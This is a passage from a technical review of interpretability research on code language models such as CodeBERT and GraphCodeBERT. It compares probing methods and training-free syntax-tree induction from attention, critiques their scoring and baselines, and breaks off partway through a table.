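In most of their tests, Anand and colleagues found more clusters than labels. GraphCodeBERT's last layer had nine clusters for the five distance labels, four for the two sibling labels, and seven for the three data-flow labels. They infer that the models encode these relations non-linearly and that simple probes are unsuitable for studying them. However, the linear maps in the previous section recovered much of the tree.

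Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of layer. The main text reports the last layer, while the structural probes worked best around layer 5. The appendix has figures for both, here for keywords paired with any other token:

| Model and layer | Distance 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CodeBERT, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
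| GraphCodeBERT, layer 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| GraphCodeBERT, layer 12 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| UniXcoder, layer 5 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| UniXcoder, layer 12 | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.53 |

Layer 5 is better at every distance, and in UniXcoder the difference is enormous.

The cluster counts are also less clear than the conclusion suggests. For keywords paired with identifiers, layer 5 of both CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT has five clusters for the five distances, which means linear encoding by the study's own criterion. However, the smallest distance between these clusters rounds to zero, so the separation is narrow at best. In the data-flow test, CodeBERT's last layer has four clusters for three labels, but the fourth contains only one pair out of 3,600. The same is true of UniXcoder, CodeT5 and PLBART. One odd pair is enough to break a perfect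 separation, but it is weak evidence that the encoding is non-linear.

A more basic difficulty is that, for siblings and data flow, Anand and colleagues concatenate the two vectors of a pair. Suppose a model represented the `if` and `:` of one statement as 1 and those of another as 2. After concatenation, the sibling pairs are (1, 1) and (2, 2), and the non-sibling pairs are (1, 2) and (2, 1). These are the corners of a square, with siblings on one diagonal and non-siblings on the other, so no straight line can separate them.

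The same holds for vectors of any length, because the point halfway between the two sibling pairs is also halfway between the two non-sibling pairs. Whenever the data include all four combinations, there must be more than two clusters, however simply the model encodes the relation. (Anand and colleagues sampled their pairs, so it is unclear how often this happened.)

In this example, the distance probe subtracts one number from the other and squares the result, which gives 0 for both sibling pairs and 1 for both non-sibling pairs. For tree distance, Anand and colleagues also subtract the vectors, but DirectProbe does not square the result. The differences are then 0 for siblings and −1 and 1 for non-siblings, which again makes three clusters. The distance probe maps each vector linearly but compares two vectors nonlinearly, so it could work perfectly on vectors for which DirectProbe finds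 too many clusters.

The scores also measure different things. Spearman correlation measures whether the predicted distances are in the right order, while DirectProbe's score measures whether it predicts the exact distance. If a probe predicted 2.0, 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 for true distances of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, its Spearman correlation would be 1, but only the first prediction would be right when rounded to a whole number.

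Having no trainable parameters safeguards a probe but also limits it, because it cannot learn which parts of a vector to ignore. DirectProbe looks for the nearest cluster using every dimension of the vectors, including those that reflect names or positions, whereas AST-Probe did best when it kept at most a sixth of CodeBERT's 768 dimensions. Anand and colleagues' plots, in which vectors group by token type rather than by place in the tree, do not contradict the structural probe's results. The plots show whole vectors, while a successful structural probe shows only that some linear map of the vectors reflects the tree.

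The finding that the information is incomplete still holds. Even in layer 5, DirectProbe misclassifies about a quarter of CodeBERT's keyword pairs, and AST-Probe gets roughly a quarter of the groups wrong.

### Probing for what code does

Distance probes and AST-Probe can only look for a tree, but a classifier probe, a small classifier trained on hidden vectors, can test for any property that researchers can label. Anjan Karmakar and Romain Robbes applied such probes to code models in *What do pre-trained code models know about code?* (2021), and their later INSPECT suite tests eight code models on 15 tasks. In *Probing pretrained models of source codes* (2022), Sergey Troshin and Nadezhda Chirkova tested for both syntax and meaning.

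According to Anand and colleagues, Troshin and Chirkova found that models encode syntax less well after fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. DirectProbe showed the same pattern in the last layer of CodeT5, where accuracy at distance 4 was 0.70 before fine-tuning and 0.53 in a version fine-tuned to summarise code. Fine-tuned models do better at their tasks, so a model can improve at its task while its probing scores fall.

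Ma, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, object to any use of tree distance. In one of their examples, a function's parameter `b` is 4 edges from both another parameter, `c`, and a `return` in the body, although its grammatical role is more like that of `c`. This is a good reason not to treat distance as a measure of similarity, but it doesn't undermine the distance probe, which is only meant to recover the tree's shape.

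They also computed distances between CodeBERT's vectors for a function that compares `a` with `b` and later returns `a`. The two occurrences of `a` were 65.78 apart, while the first `a` and `b` were 85.45 apart, even though the first `a` is closer to `b` in the tree. But these are distances between whole vectors, and the structural probe is used because whole vectors also encode names.

Ma and colleagues set four tasks. Two concern syntax: predicting whether two pieces of code are close in the syntax tree, and predicting each token's grammatical role. The other two concern relations that matter when the program runs, over short and long stretches of code. Consider:

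```
x = f()
if a == b:
    x = 0
return x
```

The line `x = 0` has a control dependence on the condition, because it runs only if the condition is true. The last line has a data dependence on both assignments, because either could supply the value of `x`. A third relation, control flow, links each line to those that can run directly after it.

The seven models did better on syntax than on these relations, and control flow was the hardest. CodeT5 and CodeBERT did well on control and data dependence, while UniXcoder was weaker. Relations in the syntax tree were easiest to detect in shallow layers, and the roles of individual tokens in deep ones. A model may therefore have no single layer that encodes its syntax, and the peak at layer 5 may apply only to the kind of information that structural probes extract.

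The information-theoretic objection applies to these relations too, since ordinary program analysis computes them from the text. But finding them takes more work than parsing, so good results would be harder to attribute to the probe alone. As with data flow in DirectProbe, the right baseline is a probe given only the names and their positions.

### Predicting the vectors instead

All the probes so far predict a property from the hidden vectors. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse with an encoding probe, which predicts the vectors from properties to estimate how much each property shapes them. A classifier's accuracy cannot show this. For example, a classifier using a speech model's vectors identified the speaker with 94.5 per cent accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3 per cent, but this does not show that the speaker shapes the vectors more, because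 the two tasks are not equally hard.

The encoding probe is a linear regression whose inputs are all the properties together. Its score is the share of the variation in the vectors that it fails to explain. To test one property, researchers remove it, train the regression again and see how much worse it gets:

contribution = share unexplained without the property − share unexplained with all properties

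Suppose the regression leaves 40 per cent unexplained with all properties, 45 per cent without syntax and 55 per cent without word identity. Syntax then explains 5 percentage points that the other properties cannot, and word identity explains 15. Separating the two addresses a weakness of ordinary probes, which can predict a grammatical category just by recognising a word that nearly always belongs to it.

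For BERT, removing either word identity or syntax made the predictions worse, and word identity mattered more. Shen, Bentum and colleagues conclude that the model encodes syntactic information beyond what the words alone explain. In a speech model fine-tuned to recognise speakers, classifiers could still identify speech sounds from the top layers, but the sounds contributed almost nothing to the vectors there. So a property can be easy to detect even when it accounts for very little of what a layer represents.

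A property's contribution depends on how many numbers describe the property. When the researchers reduced the description of words from 100 numbers to 25, its contribution in a speech model fell to about 57 per cent of the original, and with 10 numbers it fell to 29 per cent. Their syntactic properties also include word position and sentence length. BERT adds position directly to its input vectors, so part of the contribution credited to syntax may be unrelated to grammar.

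An encoding probe for code could avoid this by treating position as a separate property. A parser would supply each token's parent, depth and grammatical role without error, and the regression could also include the token's name. Comparing the tree's contribution in CodeBERT, RoBERTa and a network with random layers would show how much of that contribution comes from training on code. The result would still be a correlation, because the method measures the vectors without changing them.

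## Building a syntax tree without training

A probe can learn some grammar from the programs it is trained on, so its score is hard to interpret. Tree induction avoids this problem because it trains nothing. A researcher uses the model's attention weights or hidden vectors to compute one number for each gap between neighbouring tokens, and a fixed rule turns these numbers into a tree. If the tree resembles the parser's, the cause could be the model, a tree shape that happens to suit the code, or the researcher's choice of settings.

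### Splitting at the largest score

The method uses the rule that rebuilds a binary tree from its split heights, but with a model's scores in place of the heights. It cuts the sequence at the largest score, then cuts each part the same way until only single tokens are left. For `if a == b: return a`, whose true split heights are (4, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1), scores of 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3 would give the same tree.

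The rule is greedy, so it never revises a cut. If the second score were 0.95 instead of 0.4, the first cut would separate `if a` from `== b : return a`, and no later step could rejoin the comparison `a == b`. Some errors leave the comparison intact. If the fifth score were 0.85 instead of 0.5, the tree would contain the odd group `a == b :`, but `a == b` and `return a` would still each form a group.

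Wan and colleagues leave for future work a bottom-up method that joins the tokens with the smallest score between them first. If there are no ties and the scores stay fixed as the groups grow, this method produces the same tree, because the gap with the largest score closes last.

### Four ways to score a gap

Wan and colleagues try four distance functions. Two of them compare the hidden vectors *r* and *s* of neighbouring tokens:

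L1(r, s) = Σ |rₖ − sₖ|

L2(r, s) = √( Σ (rₖ − sₖ)² )

For the vectors (1, 2) and (4, 6), L1 is 3 + 4 = 7 and L2 is √(9 + 16) = 5. The other two functions compare the tokens' rows in a table of attention weights, P and Q. They are the Hellinger distance and the square root of the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

HEL(P, Q) = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pₖ − √qₖ)² )

JSD(P, Q) = √( (D(P‖M) + D(Q‖M)) / 2 )

Here M is the average of the two rows, and D(A‖B) = Σ aₖ · log(aₖ/bₖ) measures how far row A departs from row B. For example, the square roots of the rows (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5, 0.5) differ by 0.707 in the first and third places, so the sum of squares is 1 and the Hellinger distance is 1/√2, or 0.707. For the Jensen-Shannon score, M is (0.25, 0.5, 0.25) and each row departs from it by 0.35, so the score is the square root of 0.35, or 0.59. The nearly identical rows (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.4, 0.6, 0) have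 a Hellinger distance of only 0.07.

These scores are based on the assumption that tokens in the same group attend to the same places, whereas the alignment score is high when the attention weights between siblings are large. For example, if `return` and the final `a` both gave all their attention to `if`, neither would attend to the other, but the rule would join them because their rows would be identical.

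An attention head can give every gap the same score. This happens if every token attends only to the first token, since all the rows are then identical and every gap scores 0, or if every token attends only to itself, since no two rows then overlap and every Hellinger distance is 1. Most programming libraries return the first of several equal values, so the rule would split off the first token at every step and produce a right-branching tree regardless of the code's content. Exact ties are rare with real weights, but these cases show why a right-branching tree is a necessary baseline.

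### English experiments

Shen and colleagues introduced these distances in a study of language modelling and used them for supervised parsing a year later. They trained a network on English sentences with known trees to predict the order of the split heights, and it reached a labelled F1 of 91.8.

Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, removed the training. They had noticed that blocks of similar rows in the attention tables of English models often coincided with phrases such as "the price of plastics", so they scored the gaps with fixed distance functions, the four above and one based on cosine. They also avoided a parsing algorithm common in earlier induction work, because other researchers had found that it favours right-branching trees.

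These are some of their F1 scores on English newspaper text. The last column shows scores with an added bias towards right-branching trees. The formula for this bias is below.

| English trees | F1 | F1 with added bias |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.1 | |
| Right-branching | 39.4 | |
| XLNet-base with random weights | 19.6–20.1 | |
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 42.3 |
| RoBERTa-base | 33.8 | 42.1 |
| GPT-2 | 37.1 | 41.3 |
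| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 48.3 |

The row for random weights is the best argument for the method. An untrained network scores almost the same as random trees, whereas AST-Probe scored about half as high on untrained layers as on CodeBERT. Nearly all of a model's score above 20 must therefore come from what it learned in training.

Kim and colleagues also trained a linear layer on the newspaper trees to score the gaps between words from XLNet's hidden vectors. With random weights in XLNet, the trained layer reached 41.2, more than the pretrained XLNet achieved without it. With pretrained weights, it reached 65.1. The training-free method therefore finds much less of the structure than the vectors contain, but it cannot add structure learned from the trees, as a trained layer can.

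The models compare less well with right-branching trees. English phrases tend to extend to the right, and only XLNet-base, of the eight models tested, beat the right-branching score of 39.4 without help. Results varied widely by phrase type. BERT-base recovered 63 per cent of adverb phrases, against 38 per cent for right-branching trees, but only 28 per cent of verb phrases, against 71 per cent. The models were better at short phrases than at long ones.

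### Results for Python

Wan and colleagues applied the same procedure to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT. The table gives the overall F1 for Python and the scores for six common types of node, in per cent:

| Trees | F1 | Parameters | Attribute | Argument | List | Assignment | Statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 16.93 | 20.3 | 30.8 | 32.2 | 24.3 | 13.0 | 16.0 |
| Left-branching | 18.49 | 23.3 | 43.3 | 51.0 | 26.8 | 5.8 | 14.5 |
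| Right-branching | 26.36 | 44.1 | 43.2 | 37.9 | 34.2 | 8.3 | 22.7 |
| CodeBERT's input embeddings | 19.13 | 11.7 | 25.5 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 18.7 | 21.9 |
| CodeBERT | 45.37 | 41.0 | 66.7 | 88.4 | 56.9 | 70.5 | 66.1 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 51.34 | 96.0 | 75.5 | 67.8 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 64.0 |
| CodeBERT, with bias | 50.18 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 56.1 | 62.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with bias | 54.80 | 74.7 | 72.1 | 84.2 | 73.7 | 76.1 | 72.7 |

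Without any bias, CodeBERT scores 1.7 times as high as right-branching trees on code, and GraphCodeBERT scores 1.9 times as high. On English, BERT-base scored only 0.8 times as high. The ratios are higher on code partly because the baseline is weaker there. Every group in a right-branching tree runs to the last token. Many English clauses and verb phrases do too, but in a function with ten statements, nine end earlier.

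The input embeddings score lower than right-branching trees, so most of the structure comes from the models' layers. The table has no row for a CodeBERT with random layers, but the English results suggest that it would score close to random trees.

The scores vary widely by node type. CodeBERT recovers 88 per cent of arguments but only 41 per cent of parameter lists, fewer than right-branching trees do, while GraphCodeBERT recovers 96 per cent of parameter lists. GraphCodeBERT's figures in that row come from a single head, head 10 of layer 8, whereas CodeBERT's come from the average of all the heads in layer 8, so the gap doesn't show that GraphCodeBERT's training taught it about parameters. In the two rows with bias, both models use the average of layer 9 and the Hellinger distance, and the gap on parameter lists shrinks from 55 points to 7. Those two rows are also the fairest overall comparison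 of the models, and GraphCodeBERT leads by 4.6 points in them.

### The right-branching bias

Wan and colleagues observe that Python's syntax trees lean to the right, and they borrow a correction from Kim and colleagues. It raises the early scores more than the late ones, so that the rule tends to cut near the beginning first:

new score for gap *i* = dᵢ + λ · average(d) · (1 − (i − 1)/(m − 1))

where *m* is the number of gaps and λ sets the strength of the push. Suppose that a head gives the running example scores of 0.55, 0.30, 0.20, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70. The first cut would then isolate the final `a` and break up the return statement. The average score is 0.5, so with λ = 1 the correction adds 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The new scores are 1.05, 0.70, 0.50, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, and they produce the correct binary tree.

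Where the earlier formula has (i − 1)/(m − 1), the 2022 paper prints 1/((m − 1) × (i − 1)), which divides by zero at the first gap. With six gaps, the multipliers from the second gap onwards would be 0.80, 0.90, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96. Because they rise from left to right, they would push the tree towards left-branching, the opposite of the stated purpose. The printed formula is almost certainly a misprint of the earlier one, because a program using it could not have computed a score for the first gap.

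The bias adds 4.8 points to CodeBERT's F1 and 3.5 to GraphCodeBERT's. Wan and colleagues reason that if a model already captured the lean to the right, adding the bias would make no difference, so they conclude that the models do not capture it well. But the gains may not come from the bias alone, because they reselected the best settings after adding it. CodeBERT's best layer moved from 8 to 9 and its best distance from Jensen-Shannon to Hellinger, and GraphCodeBERT's best setting changed from a single head to a layer average. Even if the whole gain came from the bias, it would show only that differences between neighbouring rows do not capture the lean to the right, which the model could still represent somewhere else.

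The same change of settings makes it harder to explain the one loss they discuss, a lower score for assignments after they added the bias. They suggest that assignments do not branch to the right as whole programs do. The right-branching baseline supports this, since it recovers only 8 per cent of assignments. But the assignment score fell only for CodeBERT, from 70.5 to 56.1. For GraphCodeBERT it rose by 3 points, and the score for parameter lists fell by 21.

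### What the F1 score counts

Hernández López and colleagues object that the 2022 study's scoring compares binary trees with syntax trees, which are a different kind of tree, and that its scoring metric contains a random component.

The effect of the first problem is easy to calculate with the usual scoring method, which counts a group as correct if it has the right first and last tokens. The parser's tree for the running example has three distinct groups of more than one token: the whole line, `a == b` and `return a`. (The `block` and the `return_statement` cover the same two tokens, so they count once.) A binary tree over seven tokens always has six groups. Even the correct binary tree therefore contains three groups that the parser's tree lacks, and its F1 is well below 1:

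| Induced tree | Correct groups | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct binary tree | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Right-branching tree | 2 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.44 |

If a program has *n* tokens and its syntax tree has *k* distinct groups, no binary tree can have an F1 above 2k / (n − 1 + k). This maximum is lower for code with long argument lists or long blocks, where single nodes have many children. An F1 of 51 could therefore be close to the maximum or far from it, depending on the programs.

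Converting the parser's tree to a binary one before scoring would remove the ceiling, but scores would then depend on how the conversion splits nodes with more than two children. If it splits off the first child, the right-branching baseline shares four of its six groups with the converted tree and scores 0.67. If it splits off the last child, the baseline shares only two and scores 0.33, even though the code and the induced tree are the same.

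Reporting recall is a simpler solution. A method can usually raise its recall by proposing more groups, but not here, because every binary tree over the same tokens has the same number of groups. For a single program, recall equals F1 divided by the highest F1 a binary tree can reach. The correct binary tree gets 1.00 and the right-branching tree gets 0.67. Both scores count the whole line as a group, which every tree gets right.

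The random component comes from how Wan and colleagues describe a group. They represent each inner node by two of its leaves rather than by the group's first and last tokens. In their worked example, they draw the second leaf at random from three candidates. They then compare the two sets of pairs.

If the program draws leaves separately for each tree, even two identical trees can get different pairs. Suppose it pairs the first token of a group with a random token from the second part of the split. In the correct binary tree of the running example, the root pairs `if` with one of six tokens, so two separate draws agree one time in six. For the other five groups, the chances are 1/3, 1/2, 1, 1/2 and 1. On average, 3.5 of the 6 pairs would match, so a perfect copy of the tree would score 0.58.

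The program presumably does something less strict, since GraphCodeBERT could hardly recover 96 per cent of parameter lists under that rule. Even a list as short as `(self)` would match only half the time. The paper does not explain how it handles the draws.

However the scoring program works, it gives credit for groups with the wrong boundaries. In a complete Python function, a colon and a body always follow the parameter list, so the list never ends at the last token. Every group in a right-branching tree does end there, so none can have the same first and last tokens as a parameter list. The published table nevertheless gives right-branching trees 44 per cent on parameter lists. It gives left-branching trees 23 per cent, although all their groups start at the function's first token, such as `def`, and no parameter list does.

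The text calls the columns for node types F1 scores, but this is also unlikely to be right. An induced tree has no labels, so there is no way to count the groups it predicts to be assignments, for example, and precision for each type is undefined. Kim and colleagues report recall for each type of phrase, and the 2022 table has the same layout. If its columns are also recall, that would explain why nearly all of the models' scores by type are higher than their overall F1, since the extra groups in a binary tree lower F1 but not recall.

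Every row of the table uses the same metric, so the metric's flaws probably don't explain why CodeBERT scores 19 points higher than right-branching trees. But those flaws make it impossible to tell what share of Python's groups the method recovers.

### Choosing the best head and layer

The method requires no training, but a researcher must choose which attention table or hidden vectors to use and how to measure distance. CodeBERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, and averaging the heads of a layer gives a 13th attention table for that layer. With two distance functions for attention, there are 12 × 13 × 2 = 312 possible settings. The hidden vectors of the 12 layers, with two functions, add 24, for a total of up to 336. Wan and colleagues report the setting that scored best against the parser's trees and do not mention using a separate set of programs to choose it.

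Picking the highest of 336 scores favours settings that scored well by luck. Suppose F1 has a standard deviation of 20 points across programs and there are 1,000 test programs. The average F1 then has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If all the settings were equally good and their errors independent, the best score would be almost 2 points too high. An error of that size matters for GraphCodeBERT's lead of 4 to 6 points over CodeBERT, but hardly for the lead of 19 points over right-branching trees.

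Choosing on one set of programs and scoring on another removes this kind of luck. Kim and colleagues did so for English, and also checked whether a choice made on one type of text suited another. The best attention setting for XLNet-base on newspaper text scored 39.2 on a second collection of sentences, where the best possible setting scored 39.3. (Right-branching trees scored 51.9 there, partly because the sentences were shorter.)

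Separate data does not change the fact that somebody needed true trees to make the choice. Li, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, say that such results "arguably are not fully unsupervised". Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, measured how much the true trees contribute. They tuned several induction systems for English on different numbers of annotated sentences, and trained an ordinary supervised parser on the same sentences. The table shows ON-LSTM, a language model designed to reveal phrase structure, next to the parser:

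| Annotated sentences | 0 | 15 | 55 | 1,700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, tuned on them | 39.0 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Parser, trained on them | – | 42.1 | 55.5 | 81.2 |
| Parser with extra techniques | – | 53.4 | 61.2 | 85.1 |

The extra techniques were making new training sentences by swapping phrases between trees and retraining the parser on its own output. Even without them, the parser beat every induction system in the study when trained on 55 annotated sentences. Shi and colleagues therefore recommend either tuning induction systems without trees or comparing their results with those of a parser trained on the same few trees.

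Code already has a perfect parser, so the purpose of inducing trees here is to find out what CodeBERT has learned. For that, it matters how much information the method gets from the true trees. Using them to choose among 336 settings conveys at most log₂ 336, or about 8.4 bits, whereas AST-Probe learns a matrix with 98,304 entries from its training programs. Python's grammar can't fit into 8.4 bits, so any structure in the induced trees must already be in the attention table that the researcher chose.

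The choice of setting still affects what the score describes. With ON-LSTM, tuning on 15 sentences raised F1 by 12.5 points. GraphCodeBERT's 51.34 is the score of its best head, and a typical head could be much worse. The baselines should also get the same number of attempts. Kim and colleagues averaged their untrained network's scores over the possible settings but used the best setting for each trained model, so their comparison somewhat overstates the importance of training. Trying all 336 settings on a CodeBERT with random layers would show how high a score the choice of setting can produce without any learned structure.

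### Ranking heads without true trees

Li and colleagues choose heads without using annotated trees. For each head, they score the best tree that its attention rows allow. A group of tokens scores better when their attention rows are similar. To find the best tree, they use a chart parser, which considers every possible tree, so an early cut can't spoil the result as it can with the greedy rule.

Ranking heads by this cost alone fails because a head that gives every token the same attention row produces a cost of zero for every group. The method therefore also rewards trees in which the two halves of each split differ. That reward alone would favour heads in which every token attends to itself or its neighbour, which are also useless, so the method gives longer groups more weight. It then combines the trees from the highest-ranked heads, usually 30 or more.

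On English, ranking heads this way did much better than earlier methods that also used no annotated sentences. It roughly matched earlier methods that used annotated sentences to pick one head or one layer, but did worse than those that used them to pick a set of heads. So some of the heads that carry phrase structure can be identified from their attention patterns alone. Nothing in the ranking is specific to English, so it could also be applied to code, where a researcher could check it against as many correct trees as needed.

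### Scoring whole groups instead of neighbouring tokens

A gap score depends on just two tokens, although the cut may separate two long stretches of code. The gap between `b` and `:` in the running example decides whether the comparison stays in one piece, and an unusual attention row for the colon could ruin it. Zeng and Xiong (2022), in *Unsupervised and Few-shot Parsing from Pretrained Language Models*, reduce this risk by averaging over all the tokens on both sides:

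score of a cut = −(average attention weight between the two parts, in both directions)

To score the cut between `a == b` and `: return a`, the method would average 18 attention weights, nine in each direction. If those weights average 0.02 and the weights across another cut average 0.10, the scores are −0.02 and −0.10, so the method chooses the first cut. This score measures how much tokens attend to each other, whereas Kim and colleagues compare the rows of attention weights. Each cut changes the parts, so the method has to recompute the scores after every cut.

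A second version also considers the attention inside each part:

score of a group = average weight inside it − average weight between it and the rest

The best cut is the one whose two parts have the highest total. On English sentences of up to ten words, this version did about as well as the best unsupervised parsers of the time.

Zeng and Xiong then used 20 annotated sentences to retrain BERT's query and key matrices, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The resulting parser did better than an earlier one trained on 50 sentences. As with probes, however, it is hard to tell how much the original model had learned, because the new matrices can learn some of the parsing from the 20 trees.

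Research on natural language has continued, for example with *Linguistic Structure Induction from Language Models* (2024). For code, the 2022 experiment still seems to be the only one. Later studies of code models used trained probes or attention weights. Nobody appears to have rescored CodeBERT's induced trees by the first and last tokens of their groups.

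## Where the three methods agree and disagree

Researchers have applied all three methods to CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and each has recovered part of the syntax tree from both models. The results conflict on which layers show the tree best, whether attention or hidden vectors show it better, and whether GraphCodeBERT's training on data flow helps. Much of the conflict arises because the methods measure different things. The table lists the two structural probes separately because they recover different amounts of the tree.

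| | Attention analysis | Distance probe | AST-Probe | Tree induction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Attention weights of one head or layer | Hidden vectors of one layer | Hidden vectors of one layer | Attention rows or hidden vectors of neighbouring tokens |
| Training on trees | None, but trees pick out the best head | A matrix trained on parsed programs | A projection and label vectors trained on parsed programs | None, but trees pick out the best of up to 336 settings |
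| Can recover | Pairs of siblings | Distances between all pairs of tokens | The whole labelled tree | A binary tree without labels |
| Proper baseline | Heads that attend to a fixed position; random layers | Word order; random layers | Random layers; a model of English | Right-branching trees; random layers with the same choice of settings |
| A positive result establishes | Some heads mainly link siblings | A linear map of the vectors reflects the shape of the tree | A small subspace reflects groups and labels | Neighbouring tokens tend to differ more where larger groups meet |
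| A negative result leaves open | Many heads may share the work, or pass information through other tokens | The vectors may encode the tree in a non-linear way | The same, or too few training programs | Other information may hide the tree |

"Random layers" is a copy of CodeBERT whose layers have random weights. Of the table's studies on code, only AST-Probe includes this baseline.

### The best layer

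Wan and colleagues found the highest attention alignment in layer 11 of CodeBERT and layer 12 of GraphCodeBERT. Structural probes did best on vectors from layers 4 and 5, and tree induction did best on attention from layers 8 and 9. But attention and vectors with the same layer number come from different stages of the computation, because each layer computes its attention weights from the previous layer's output vectors. Attention in layer 8, for example, reflects the vectors of layer 7.

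Information can also stay in a vector for many layers, because each layer adds its output to the vector it received instead of replacing it. For example, in `if a == b: return a`, a head in layer 3 might link `:` and `if`, and add to the colon's vector the information that it belongs to an `if` statement. A probe could then detect the relation in layer 5, even if no head in layer 5 links the tokens. In layer 11, another head could use the stored information to find the `if` again and copy something else from it. The relation would then appear in the attention of layers 3 and 11, and in the vectors of every layer from 3 onwards.

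High alignment in layer 11 is therefore also evidence about the vectors of layer 10, which must contain enough information for the head to pick out siblings. This means that the tree can't have vanished after the probes' peak in layer 5. The results that Anand and colleagues obtained with DirectProbe, which clusters vectors instead of training a probe, show how gentle the decline is. These are the accuracies for CodeBERT on pairs that begin with a keyword:

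| Layer | Siblings | Non-siblings | Tree distance (average of five distances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| 9 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 12 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.71 |

Layer 9 is almost as good as layer 5, so the "best layer" for vectors is a slight preference among several good ones.

The low attention alignment in the middle of the network is harder to explain. Saad and Sharma found that the best head in layer 5 had an alignment of only 34.7 per cent when they used attention weights, but 63.9 per cent when they measured how much each token contributes to the output. Part of the reason may be the special token at the end of the input, which received the most attention between layers 5 and 7 and so left less for the code.

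Suppose `:` gives the end token an attention weight of 0.80, `if` 0.15 and all the other tokens together 0.05. `if` gets three quarters of the attention that goes to code, but its weight is below the cut-off of 0.3, so the link doesn't count towards the alignment score. If the end token took only 0.20, the same three-quarters share would give `if` 0.60 and the link would count. This can't be the whole explanation, because attention to the special token at the start of the input rose again from layer 7 to layer 10.

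*Benchmarking Language Models for Code Syntax Understanding* (2022) uses a measure that needs no cut-off. For each true relation between two tokens, it checks whether the related token is among the *k* code tokens that receive the most attention. With *k* = 1, the link from `:` to `if` would count in both cases above. Unlike the alignment score, this measure also penalises a head for every relation the head misses. However, it treats a weight of 0.15 like one of 0.60, although the smaller weight usually moves less information.

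The peak in the deep layers seems to be reproducible with the original cut-off. Saad and Sharma give two figures for attention weights in layer 10, but one of them, 67.8 per cent, is probably for layer 11, because it is so close to the 67.25 per cent that Wan and colleagues found there. The deep layers lose their advantage with Anand and colleagues' lower cut-off and F-score ranking, so layer 11 stands out only for the accuracy of one head's few large weights.

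The evidence for layers 8 and 9 in tree induction is weaker still. Wan and colleagues report only the best setting for each model, so the gap between these layers and the others is unknown.

Even with a single method, the best layer can depend on the property being tested. Ma and colleagues detected relations between pieces of code best in layers 2 to 4, but the roles of single tokens best in deep layers. They suggest that the additional properties encoded in deep vectors make the relations harder to detect. To compare layers fairly, researchers would have to test the same relation on the same programs with every method.

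### Attention or hidden vectors

Wan and colleagues induced better trees from attention than from hidden vectors, and they conclude that attention is the more effective source. They don't report the scores for vectors, so the size of the gap is unknown. Attention also had more chances to produce the best result, since it accounted for 312 of the 336 possible settings.

The model computes attention from its vectors, so attention can't contain more information about the syntax tree than those vectors do. The useful comparison is which of the two makes the tree easier to find with a method that has no trained parameters.

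Hernández López and colleagues argue that the vectors did badly because Wan and colleagues used all 768 dimensions, most of which encode things other than syntax. Suppose the squared difference between neighbouring vectors in the running example has one part that reflects the tree and another that reflects names and everything else:

| Gap | `if` – `a` | `a` – `==` | `==` – `b` | `b` – `:` | `:` – `return` | `return` – `a` |
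|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Everything else | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The induction rule uses only the totals, so it cuts first at the 7, between `==` and `b`. This breaks up the comparison, even though the vectors contain the correct split heights. A projection that kept only the tree part would recover the correct tree.

Attention already applies a filter of this kind. Each head in CodeBERT reduces a hidden vector of 768 numbers to a query of 64. Two tokens with the same query have identical attention rows, even if their hidden vectors differ, so comparing attention rows is a little like comparing vectors in a small, learned subspace. Many heads use subspaces that have little to do with syntax, which is why the result depends so much on the choice of head. Wan and colleagues were in effect comparing filtered vectors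 with unfiltered ones.

AST-Probe recovers much of the syntax tree from filtered vectors, but this doesn't settle the dispute, because its filter was trained on 20,000 trees per language. Its scores also count labelled groups, so they can't be compared with the 2022 scores for induced trees.

Researchers could decide the question by running tree induction inside the probed subspace. They would learn a projection on one set of programs, apply it to the vectors of different programs, and use the distances between neighbouring projected vectors as gap scores. They would then induce trees from attention for those same programs and compare both sets of trees with the parser's, counting a group as correct if it has the right first and last tokens. Most of this already exists, because AST-Probe rebuilds its trees with the same cutting rule. Researchers would still need a score that doesn't use labels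 and attention trees for the same programs.

The projection has 98,304 parameters trained on true trees, so a fair comparison would also train the attention method, for example by using the same programs to learn a weight for each of the 144 heads. Both procedures should also be run on a CodeBERT with random layers, to show how much of the parsing comes from the training itself. A stricter version would train the projection on Java and test it on Python, so that it couldn't memorise Python's grammar.

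If the projected vectors gave better trees than attention, but only with CodeBERT's trained layers, Hernández López and colleagues' objection would be right. If attention still did better, where a token attends would reveal groups that distances in a linear subspace miss. This is possible because attention rows also depend on the other tokens and on the softmax.

### Training on data flow

GraphCodeBERT is CodeBERT with additional training, but the size and direction of the difference between them depend on the test:

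| Test on Python | CodeBERT | GraphCodeBERT |
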